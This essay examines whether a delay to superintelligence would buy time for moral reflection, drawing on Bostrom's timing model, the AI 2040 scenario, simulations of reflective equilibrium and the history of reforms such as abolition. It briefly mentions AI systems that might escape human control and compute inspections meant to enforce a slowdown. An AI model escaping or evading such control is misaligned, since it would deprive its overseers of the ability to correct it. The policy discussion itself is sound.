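# How Much Moral Progress a Delay Could Buy: Evidence on the Speed of Collective Moral Reflection

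## The claim that a delay would give societies time to clarify their values

Several philosophers and AI researchers want to postpone certain technological steps, above all building superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task). Some of them argue that the extra years would let humanity work out what it values before it commits itself. Opinions on slavery, the status of women and punishment have changed greatly over three centuries, and this argument can draw on research by historians, survey researchers, psychologists and philosophers into how such changes happen and how long they take.

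A delay here means any deliberate postponement of advanced AI or of another irreversible step, whether by a pause, a slowdown or a ban. Proposals range from six months to a million years. Moral change is any lasting shift in a society's moral opinions, laws or practices. Researchers can at least partly measure its speed, so we can ask how much would happen in one year, ten years, thirty years or a century. Moral progress is moral change for the better, by a standard that somebody has to state.

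### The argument in steps

Defenders of delay seldom write the moral argument out in full. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. Some decisions that lie ahead may be irreversible.
2. The values on which people would now make those decisions are probably mistaken in part, or not yet formed.
3. More time before the decisions allows more reflection.
4. Reflection tends to improve values.
5. So a delay makes the eventual decisions better.

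Irreversibility of this kind is usually called lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become very hard to ever change. Advanced AI could cause it because a government or company could build its own values into systems that then run much of the economy and the armed forces, and these systems don't age as rulers do. Settling other galaxies is a more remote example.

The standard evidence that present values are mistaken is the record of past moral mistakes. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill made this case in a 2018 interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He said that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery as necessary for others to live well. If a thinker like that could be so wrong, people today probably hold views that their descendants will find appalling. On other questions, such as who should own a galaxy,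 hardly anyone has a considered opinion.

This record shows that confident moral views have often been wrong by today's standards, but not that reflection corrected them. Wars, economic change and the deaths of older generations are other possible explanations, and each implies a different speed of moral change. A society could also spend the extra years quarrelling instead of reflecting. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher and a leading advocate of long reflection, concedes that today's political discourse falls far below the standard such reflection would need.

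The claim also depends on two unstated conditions, that reflection achieves something within the delay and that whoever holds power at the end acts on the result. Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering and whom MichaelA also excerpts, sees a problem with the second condition. A future controlled by careful, open-minded altruists is the one least likely to go badly anyway. Most of the danger lies in futures where such people lose control of events, and nobody there would act on what reflection had produced.

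### How long a delay, and for what

The best-known proposal for a short delay is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, but no leading laboratory stopped.

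Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, sees most value in a brief pause at a much later point. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives. Waiting costs lives, because people go on dying of ordinary causes. It also saves lives, because safety research lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone. In his simplest model with a falling risk, the best waiting time in years is

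t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1 in 40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets comes to 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove a fifth of what remains every year: the formula then gives a wait of a little over three years. A starting risk of 50% gives about seven years, and 5% gives none. In a richer model Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. For many settings the best course is then to reach that stage quickly and pause there for "months or a small number of years".

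This calculation does not account for improvements in values. One could include them by treating p₀ as the chance of locking in disastrous values and r as the rate at which public reflection reduces that chance. If the chance started at 50% and only people now alive counted, no delay, however short, would be worthwhile unless reflection removed more than about 2.3% of the remaining risk each year. This estimate is crude because it treats bad values as equivalent to universal death and leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom notes, citing his own earlier work, that including them can justify very long delays.

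The most detailed plan for a longer delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its six authors call the scenario Plan A because they recommend it, though they do not predict it. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explained in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. The problems listed are loss of control over AI, concentrated power, mass job loss and governments with too little time to make policy.

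Moral reflection has a secondary place in Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some passages of the scenario, describes developers stopping in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Meanwhile, something between research and debate goes on about which values the systems should have, and whether they should obey governments, follow the general will or look for moral truth. Alexander expects no grand agreement at the end. Each country would probably give its AIs its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would bargain over the conflicts.

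Kokotajlo isn't sure that ten years would be enough even for the technical work. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He also expects social change to lag behind AI because people would still think at "1x speed", though AI advisers would help them move faster.

Open-ended moratoria set conditions for resuming development instead of an end date. A later statement from the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public buy-in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that makes safety the condition for going ahead. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further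 with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator is operating. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the ban as permanent. Even Anthropic, a leading developer, said in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing". The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) attributed this position to signs that the latest models could escape human control.

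These arguments are mainly about technical safety. Public buy-in comes closest to a moral condition, but people can consent to a technology without having examined their own values.

Reflection becomes the main purpose only in the longest proposed delays. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking irreversible steps. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists suggested lengths. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)", with the Renaissance as a rough model. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview spoke of perhaps a million years. He argues that if civilisation may last for billions of years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection is like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

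In the passages MichaelA quotes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), ordinary life and most kinds of progress continue during the period of reflection. Each bold step that could lock in much of the future has to wait until people are confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming at, though reflection need not be finished by then. Critics such as the economist Robin Hanson reply that the period could never begin on those terms. According to the EA Forum entry, they object that cutting the risk of catastrophe almost to zero would itself require the large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and human enhancement that the reflection is supposed to inform.

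MacAskill and the defenders of Plan A also disagree about who should do the moral thinking. In Alexander's account, superintelligences consult with governments after 2040 and solve whichever philosophical problems can be solved, so the main task for the decade is to build machines that people can trust with that work. MacAskill has called it reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it. He would have AI systems supply arguments and let people draw the conclusions, at least at first. On his view, people have to change their minds, so the timetable depends on how quickly they do.

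### Why a delay may not last

Reflection may need centuries, but Alexander gives four reasons to doubt that a delay could survive politically for very long. The most immediate is that treaties lapse. The START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for about three decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted, by his count, barely two years. Plan A is no more hopeful about a complete halt to AI progress, which it calls Plan S. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

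Hidden computing power is a separate problem. By one estimate, inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. The same analysis suggests that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to train a dangerous system would need somewhat more than ten years to reach runaway self-improvement.

Hardware also gets cheaper. Since 1945 the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years. Thirty more years at that pace would cut it by a factor of between a thousand and thirty thousand, not counting better algorithms. Once a university laboratory can train a dangerous system, too many people could do so for inspectors to watch them all. Each year of waiting also adds to the cumulative risk from dangers that advanced AI might help avert, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander thinks this last consideration allows somewhat longer delays than the other three,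 but still "decades and not centuries".

A delay can also fail by lasting too long. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might become permanent, and that the apparatus needed to enforce it might push the world towards totalitarian rule, itself a form of lock-in. Some critics add that a pause would slow moral change. The history of moratoria can help test that claim.

If these estimates are roughly right, a successful negotiated delay would last a decade or two. A thirty-year delay would match the START record, and a century-long delay would need a kind of political stability that none of these precedents offers.

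### Five meanings of "clarifying values"

The claim that a society had clarified its values during a ten-year delay could mean at least five different things. The death penalty is a convenient case for distinguishing them.

Surveys that repeat the same question can track changes in opinion, such as the share of people who oppose executions. The evidence for legal change is the date of a reform and the number of countries that adopt it. Neither opinion nor law is a reliable guide to the other. France, for example, abolished the death penalty in 1981, when most people polled still wanted to keep it.

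Convergence is a narrowing of moral differences between people, groups or countries. To detect it, researchers have to measure the spread of views as well as the average, because an average can change while the differences stay the same. In a country with as many old people as young, for example, opposition to executions might rise from 30% to 48% among the old and from 50% to 68% among the young. National opposition would then rise 18 points, from 40% to 58%, but the gap between the generations would still be 20 points.

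People's views can become better reasoned. On the death penalty, for example, they might learn how often courts convict the innocent and whether executions deter murder, notice where their principles conflict with their judgments about particular cases, and adjust both until they fit. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Someone may reach it without changing her opinion, so an opinion survey would not detect the improvement. Researchers need to test people's knowledge, consistency and handling of counterarguments, preferably before and after they reflect.

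Views can also become more correct, but a trend alone cannot show that they have. A rise of 18 points could be a move towards the truth or away from it. From 1907 onwards, some thirty American states passed laws for the compulsory sterilisation of people they classed as unfit, so the states came to agree on a policy that almost everyone now condemns. Judging the past by present opinion does not solve the problem, because any change that led to the present would then look like progress. Anyone who calls a change progress has to name a standard from outside the trend, such as less suffering or wider protection of basic rights, and defend it against people who prefer another.

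Agreement is at best indirect evidence of correctness. In an interview that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill said that if there is a correct moral view, he would hope that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more suspicious of the idea that one exists. But indoctrination also produces agreement, and Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill have since argued that convergence is far from assured.

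The speed at which opinion changes can be measured in points per decade, the change over ten years in the percentage of people who hold a view. If the imaginary country took thirty years to go from 40% to 58%, it moved at 18 ÷ 3 = 6 points per decade. At that pace, opinion would move 0.6 of a point during a one-year delay, far too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect, since its margin of error is about three points either way. It would move 6 points in ten years and 18 in thirty, enough to turn a minority of 40% into a majority. The pace could not continue for another century, because adding 60 points to 58% would exceed 100%, so over spans that long opinion has to level off, turn back or move on to questions that surveys have not yet asked.

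## What theory predicts about reflection and agreement

Opinion in a country can move several points per decade for thirty years while its people remain as divided as before. Whether more reflection would lead them to agree depends on how reflection works. Moral philosophers usually describe it as a search for reflective equilibrium.

### Why the method can have many resting points

John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Carl Knight writes in *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it has since become the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with judgments she already holds and looks for principles that would explain them. When an attractive principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other, and she goes back and forth until nothing needs changing.

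Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives the example of someone who believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. She also believes that a bystander must not push a man into the path of a runaway trolley to save five workmen, but may divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one. She considers the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle fits her views about the judge and the push but not her view about the side track. She can give up that view, or keep it and look for a more complicated principle. Either way she may end up with a coherent position, and reflective equilibrium doesn't determine which option she should choose.

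So even one person's reflection may be able to end in several different places. Rawls accepted this, as Knight notes, and also accepted that the path reflection takes might affect where it ends. Two people have more ways to reach different conclusions. They may start from different judgments, or one may care more about simple principles and the other about keeping her original convictions. In Rawls's preferred "wide" version, people consider every plausible principle and the arguments for it, though he doubted that anyone could finish. Even if two people did, they could still disagree about which arguments were convincing.

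### Simulations of the method

How often people would part is hard to settle by argument, so several philosophers have turned the method into computer programs. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a set of sentences linked by valid arguments. A simulated thinker accepts some of the sentences (her commitments) and chooses others as principles (her theory). She scores each combination of commitments and theory by the formula

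Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. Account is high when the theory implies her commitments and little else. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications, and faithfulness falls when she drops commitments she started with. She picks the best theory for her commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes.

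In two batches of 500 runs, 95% and 88% of the end points had the highest possible score, so the thinker seldom gets stuck in a poor view. But several views can share the highest score. In one example with seven sentences, she starts with five commitments and can choose between two rival principles, each of which implies three of the commitments and contradicts one. The program breaks the tie at random, so she ends up with one of two equally good but incompatible views. When Beisbart and colleagues reversed one starting commitment, the tie disappeared.

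Freivogel ran a version of this program on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each about seven sentences, with two random starting positions for each set. That made 26,000 simulated thinkers, paired by set. Just over half (13,621) reached a full equilibrium, a top-scoring state in which the theory implies all of the thinker's commitments and nothing else. Of these, 77% had only one such equilibrium. But among the 2,444 pairs in which both thinkers had exactly one, the two thinkers had the same equilibrium in only 648 (27%).

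Reflection did help on a looser test, which counts two positions as compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, although 17% of the pairs that started out compatible finished incompatible. Freivogel attributes the overall gain to the preference for systematic theories, which leaves thinkers fewer theories to choose from. With a weight of 0.55 on systematicity, 57% of the final pairs were compatible, compared with 23% at a weight of 0.10. The other weights also differed between those runs.

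These figures probably make the method look better than it is. All the thinkers knew the same arguments and gave the three criteria the same weights, unlike real people, and a realistic moral question may involve more than a hundred sentences. But the arguments were random, so the percentages show how the method behaves on random arguments rather than on real moral ones.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, also asked what happens to people who begin in agreement. They simulated ten thinkers who classify cases made up of five yes-or-no features. Each thinker's rule consists of a model case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the model and still fall under the rule. Some cases carry an intuition that may conflict with the rule. When it does, the thinker can change the model case, change the tolerance, suppress the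 intuition or postpone the case.

The program guarantees that every thinker reaches an equilibrium. When the ten thinkers began with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they began with the same rule, they still tended to reach different equilibria. Having more intuitions increased the disagreement, because every conflict was another chance to choose differently. The thinkers mostly agreed only if they also met the cases in the same order, ranked the features alike, had the same number of intuitions and tended to resolve conflicts in the same way.

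Nobody in either program talks to anyone else. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would produce agreement faster, much as courts become more consistent by following precedent. That is plausible, but following precedent makes judges agree even when the first ruling was wrong.

### Moorhouse and MacAskill's case against convergence

Unlike most of the simulated thinkers, real people start with a good deal in common. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think this is weaker evidence for future agreement than it looks. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. They call this WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational. The motivation is a wish to do whatever is best, so someone who learned that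 a different course was better would switch to it.

The bar for agreement is very high because it rests on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that assumption, two groups could agree on nearly everything now in dispute and each still think the other's ideal future would waste most of that value. A society deciding whether to end a delay might need much less agreement.

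Their explanation of present agreement begins with goods that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and autonomy. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure disease. With enough technology, they would disagree about what to aim for, because the life with the most pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. This seems right about the distant future, but it matters less for a delay of ten or thirty years, when there would probably still be plenty of disease and poverty for both to work on.

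Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Under intense pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This shows that people can come to agree without any moral insight, but also that the agreement can last.

The central step in the argument is Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion that reflection may be at least partly a random walk through possible views, and that humanity has not yet walked far. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. How far views diverge depends on how random the walk is, because if good arguments steer people the same way, more reflection brings them closer. Baumgaertner and Lassiter showed that a sensible method can scatter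 people who start together, but the intuitions in their program are mostly arbitrary labels, so their result doesn't show how strongly good arguments steer people in ethics.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also don't think that past convergence has to continue. Countries may have drawn together because liberal values happened to win, because industrial economies reward them, or because trade and the fear of war discourage countries from being different. Many groups who suffered discrimination also won their rights by protesting and organising. Chickens can't protest or organise, and people could design digital minds never to complain. If these explanations are right, extra time would help least with moral questions where the victims can't speak up for themselves.

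Moorhouse and MacAskill finish with a dilemma about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks. Careful people then have something to converge on, so Moorhouse and MacAskill consider agreement more likely in this case. But they doubt that people would act on the correct view, which might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, people may avoid learning anything that would demand sacrifices. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate, people may accept the truth and carry on as before, as many do with appeals to give to charity.

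The claim that the truth would look alien is speculative, however, and a law can hold people to a principle that only weakly motivates them, as tax law does. A bigger difficulty for defenders of delay is that even if realism is correct and there is a moral truth, finding it could take ten thousand years.

If realism is false and the right view for each person is the one she would reach after ideal reflection, the gap between what morality requires and what she wants is smaller. But there is little reason to expect different people's reflections to end in the same place. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to "free parameters", questions that a moral theory leaves open. Two people could both decide to maximise pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer should have them. They could also disagree about how to reflect, including how far to depart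 from their first intuitions. As an invented example, two people with an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions would have only about an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten.

This is a strong argument against expecting people to agree exactly on what to do with a galaxy, but a much weaker one against expecting them to agree on less detailed questions, such as whether a state may torture prisoners. A shared human psychology might be enough to produce agreement on those.

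### Reasons for optimism

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that high hopes for non-religious ethics were not irrational. Open and widespread disbelief in God was recent, he argued, and many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960, so nobody could yet tell whether it would reach agreement as mathematics has. In *On What Matters* (2011), he went further and argued that the best versions of three rival ethical traditions support the same principles.

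Parfit and the random-walk argument start from almost the same premise, that people have not done much moral reflection yet. Parfit took this as a reason for hope, while Moorhouse and MacAskill take it as a reason to expect differences to grow. The premise alone supports neither conclusion. It only means that present disagreement is poor evidence about the end result. Surveys of philosophers are a better test of which way the field is heading.

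Some advocates of long reflection doubt that time alone would be enough. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, lists other obstacles in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. People overrate their competence at philosophy, compete for status but hardly ever discuss this openly, and fall for plausible-sounding arguments. Dai still has hope because humanity seems to have made progress anyway, for reasons Dai finds mysterious. Toby Ord replied that he largely agrees, and that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have together brought dramatic improvements over thousands of years. However, gains over such a long period provide very little evidence about how much progress to expect in ten years.

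A more promising defence of short delays is that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and evidence from places that have legalised it could then settle the matter within years. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many disputes are like this and that AI could clear up factual and logical mistakes, but they argue that people with different starting points might still diverge without making any mistakes. Researchers can test how much disagreement would be left by giving opposing groups the same facts and measuring how far apart they remain.

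People can also get much of what they value without agreeing. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return, both think the world has improved. Similarly, most people might want a familiar kind of utopia in the Milky Way while a minority wanted to fill the other reachable galaxies with as much wellbeing as possible, and both groups could have nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this kind of compromise more realistic than WAM-convergence. It could work even if only a small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, reached the correct view. The considerations in the essay led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, from under 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%.

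In bargains of this kind, someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who cares. A small group that held all the power might not include anyone with the correct view, and a majority might ban things that only a minority values. Knight describes Rawls's later idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Because they have their own reasons, this consensus is less exposed to shifts in bargaining power. If compromise is the realistic aim, a delay would be better spent on institutions that enforce bargains and prevent threats than on waiting for people to agree.

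### An illustration: random steps and a shared pull

A simple calculation illustrates the central issue in the dispute, though it does not model any real population. Two people's views start at the same point on a line, and each moves by an independent random step every period, with a standard deviation of 1. After n steps, each position has a variance of n, so the gap between them has a variance of 2n. After 100 steps, the typical (root-mean-square) gap is √200, or about 14.

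Now add a pull. Before every random step, both people move 10% of the way towards a shared point. The pull could come from moral truth, from a common psychology or from social pressure. The typical gap no longer grows without limit but settles at

D = σ × √(2 / (k(2 − k)))

where σ is the size of the random steps and k is the strength of the pull. With σ = 1 and k = 0.1, D is about 3.2. Pairs who start further apart than that converge, and pairs who start closer diverge. The table gives the typical gap for different strengths of pull.

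| Pull per step | Start together, after 10 steps | Start together, after 100 steps | Start 10 apart, after 10 steps | Start 10 apart, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The simulations fit this pattern fairly well. Most of Freivogel's pairs began with incompatible views, and on average they became more alike. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's thinkers could begin with the same rule, in which case they could only diverge. Freivogel's program also includes a preference for systematic theories, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter's lacks, and this may have moved views closer together.

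More time therefore helps agreement only if the pull is strong relative to the noise. With a pull of 1%, two people who start 10 apart are no closer after 100 steps. With a pull of 10%, they mostly converge in the first ten steps, and the next ninety add little. Both people must also be pulled towards the same point. If realism is false, they could be pulled towards different points. If those points were 10 apart and the pull was 10% per step, the gap between the two people would settle at about 10.5, however long they reflected. The value of a ten-year delay also depends heavily on whether a step takes a month or a generation, which the calculation does not determine.

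Researchers could estimate the pull toward agreement by interviewing the same people at least three times. They would use the first interview to sort pairs of people into near and far, then check whether the far pairs moved closer between the second and the third. Comparing only the first two interviews would mislead them, because errors in the answers make some pairs look far apart by accident, and those pairs would look closer next time even if nobody had changed their mind. If the spread of views in the whole population also shrank, the pull would be stronger than whatever drives views apart. If the spread stayed the same, the population would probably have settled already, and more years of the same kind of reflection would add no agreement.

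An experimenter could measure the noise by giving similar people the same arguments in different random orders and comparing their final views. It is harder to tell whether people agree because of good reasons or because of conformity. The best evidence would come from groups that start with opposed views, receive the same facts and arguments, and have no contact with each other. If they still reached the same view, social pressure between the groups could not explain the agreement.

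## How long past moral and legal reforms took

Theory does not establish whether a step in moral reflection takes a month or a generation. For whole societies, we can estimate the time roughly from the dates of past reforms, as long as we choose the start and end dates by the same rule in every case.

### Timing reforms by one rule

The table times nine reforms using three stages, starting when people first organised to demand a change in national law. The first stage ends when a country passes a law that lasts, the second when more than half of the world's countries have such a law, and the third when people mostly obey it. Six of the reforms succeeded somewhere, and three stalled or went into reverse. Some dates are approximate because historians disagree about which reform society or meeting came first.

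| Reform | Campaign begins | First lasting national law | Years | Most countries | Further years | People mostly obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the slave trade | 1787 | 1792 (Denmark); 1807 (Britain) | 5; 20 | No reliable count | – | 1860s, across the Atlantic |
| Ending slavery | 1787 | 1804 (Haiti); 1833 (Britain) | 17; 46 | 1888 (all of the Americas) | 55 after Britain | Not yet everywhere |
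| Votes for women | 1848 | 1893 (New Zealand) | 45 | About 1950 | About 55 | 1965 in the US South |
| Abolishing the death penalty | 1845 | 1863 (Venezuela) | 18 | 2015 | 152 | Almost at once |
| Same-sex marriage | Mid-1980s | 2000 (Netherlands) | About 15 | Not reached | About 25 so far | Almost at once |
| Ending foot-binding | 1874 | 1912 (China) | 38 | China only | – | 1919 in one district, later elsewhere |
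| US Equal Rights Amendment | 1923 | None | Over 100 so far | – | – | – |
| Banning battery cages for hens | 1967 | 1981 (Switzerland) | 14 | Not reached | Over 40 so far | – |
| US prohibition of alcohol | 1869 | None (1919 law repealed in 1933) | – | – | – | Never |

The first two rows have two figures each because the earliest laws came from outside the organised campaign. A royal decree ended the Danish slave trade, and enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolution. Using the British dates, the six successful reforms took between 15 and 46 years to produce a first national law, with a median of 29. They took another half-century or much longer to spread to most countries.

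The British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787 with a committee in London. The historian David Brion Davis recounts in The New York Review of Books that the House of Lords blocked an abolition bill in 1792 and that Parliament passed one in 1807. Slavery itself continued. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his research on the abolitionists, Christopher Leslie Brown explains that they had expected slavery to decline once the supply of captives stopped. They took about ten years to start pressing for emancipation, and Parliament granted it in 1833. Most of the 800,000 people it freed had to keep working without pay for several more years as "apprentices".

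Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, 101 years after the London committee first met. Mauritania did so only in 1981 and made slaveholding a crime in 2007. No country now permits slavery, but it continues underground in many places, as Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Compliance came much faster where only the state had to change its behaviour. A government that abolishes the death penalty can stop executing people, and registrars can marry same-sex couples within weeks of a new law, but ending slavery or foot-binding required millions of private people to give something up. Women's suffrage falls in between. American women won the vote in 1920, but officials in the South kept most Black women from voting until 1965.

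The death penalty also shows that counting countries can be misleading, because a few countries can use a practice more even as most give it up. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) reports that 113 countries had abolished the death penalty completely by the end of that year, and 145 had done so in law or practice. Yet its *Death sentences and executions 2025* records 2,707 executions, 78% more than the year before, not counting the thousands it believes China carried out. Iran alone accounted for about 80% of the recorded total. Amnesty International also reported that executions resumed in Japan, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

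Same-sex marriage spread faster than most reforms. Ten countries allowed it by the end of 2010, 28 by the end of 2020 and 38 by early 2025. Parliament changed the law in the Netherlands, courts forced the change in South Africa and the United States, and Irish voters approved it in a referendum. Many countries had first created civil partnerships, as Denmark did in 1989. At two more countries a year, a majority of countries would allow it in the mid-2050s. But most countries that allow it are in Europe and the Americas, and about sixty others still punish gay sex, so the pace may well drop.

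Foot-binding disappeared faster than any of the other practices once it began to decline. Davis cites a study of a conservative rural area south of Beijing where the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. That is a drop of 5 points in the first decade and an average of 47 points per decade over the next two. The damage to the bones is permanent, so the figures presumably describe girls growing up at each date.

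Marriage customs probably explain the sudden collapse of footbinding. Chinese families would not let their sons marry women with natural feet, so a family that stopped binding on its own would ruin its daughter's prospects, even if it disliked the practice. Reformers got parents to promise both not to bind their daughters' feet and to accept daughters-in-law with unbound feet. Once enough families had promised, the others no longer had a reason to hold out. Almost nothing would have changed during a ten-year delay in the 1890s, but a great deal would have changed during one a decade later.

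### How the start date changes the answer

For the British slave trade alone, the first stage lasted between 15 and 119 years, depending on which event before 1807 counts as the start. The Sentience Institute, which studies past movements for lessons about animal farming, includes three plausible starting points in its chronology: the *Somerset* court case of 1772, which freed an enslaved man whose owner wanted to ship him out of England (35 years), the committee of 1787 (20 years), and the parliamentary debate on gradual abolition in 1792 (15 years). The Quakers, a dissenting Protestant group, resolved to rid themselves of slaveholding in 1758, which gives 49 years. A handful of Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested in writing in 1688, which gives 119.

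The best starting date depends on the question being considered. Counting from 1787 is the better guide to what a delay could add if a society already has an active campaign on the question, while counting from 1688 is better if hardly anyone has thought about it, as with the ownership of other galaxies. The choice of starting date also matters for the death penalty. Venezuela's abolition law came 18 years after American abolitionists formed a national society, but 99 years after the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria published the book that made the case against executions famous.

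### Campaigns that stalled or went backwards

Historians write far more about campaigns that won than about those that lost, which makes reform look quicker than it is. Suppose ten campaigns start in the same year. Four succeed, after 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and the other six are still trying after more than a century. Someone who studies only the successes will report an average of 35 years, although most of the campaigns have gone more than 100 years without succeeding.

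The Equal Rights Amendment would write equality between the sexes into the US Constitution. Supporters first brought it to Congress in 1923, and Congress passed it in 1972. By the deadline in 1982, 35 states had ratified it, three short of the number required, and several had voted to withdraw. Three more ratified it between 2017 and 2020, but the national archivist declined to certify the amendment because the deadline had passed. Most Americans had long supported equal rights for women by then, so it failed more because of the rules for amending the Constitution than because of a lack of reflection.

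Campaigners for farm animals have won laws, but the practice they oppose has kept growing. A British farmer founded Compassion in World Farming in 1967, and Switzerland decided in 1981 to phase out battery cages, the small wire cages used for egg-laying hens. The European Union made a similar decision in 1999, but it gave farmers until 2012 to comply and still allowed larger cages. The number of chickens slaughtered worldwide each year has grown about tenfold since the early 1960s, to more than 70 billion.

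Some reforms were later reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. American campaigners against alcohol, many of whom blamed drink for poverty and violence against wives, needed 50 years to win Prohibition, which lasted 14 years.

### What drove the reforms

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah concluded in *The Honor Code* that good arguments against duelling, foot-binding and the Atlantic slave trade did not soon lead to reform. Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion* reports his finding that people widely agreed these practices were wrong long before effective movements against them arose. This suggests that moral argument did not set the pace of reform. In Appiah's view, what changed was the practices' connection with honour.

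In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with an earl who had accused him of dishonesty. The law and the church both condemned duelling, but he thought a gentleman had no choice. By then merchants, lawyers and doctors were fighting duels too, and newspapers mocked them for it. Duelling no longer showed that a man was an aristocrat, and the custom died out. In China, the reformer Kang Youwei also pointed to ridicule when he told the emperor in 1898 that foot-binding led foreigners to mock the country.

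Davis accepts that honour played a part but thinks Appiah underrates argument. Kang also claimed that women with bound feet had weak children who could not compete with Europeans, and this argument seems to have been new. The public case against slavery was newer still. Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke had all defended some form of slavery, and large numbers of people in Britain, France and America first encountered antislavery writing in the late eighteenth century. The British Parliament acted within a few decades of that. So arguments may work fairly quickly once they reach a wide public, but they can circulate among a few people for centuries first.

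Brown also points out that many people in eighteenth-century Britain were sincerely horrified by what they learned about the slave trade but did nothing about it. He thinks this is normal, because people usually find it easier to justify an uncomfortable practice than to change their lives. Those who did act nearly always had another purpose as well. The Quakers wanted to preserve their religious identity, and Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's most important organiser, wanted to make a name for himself.

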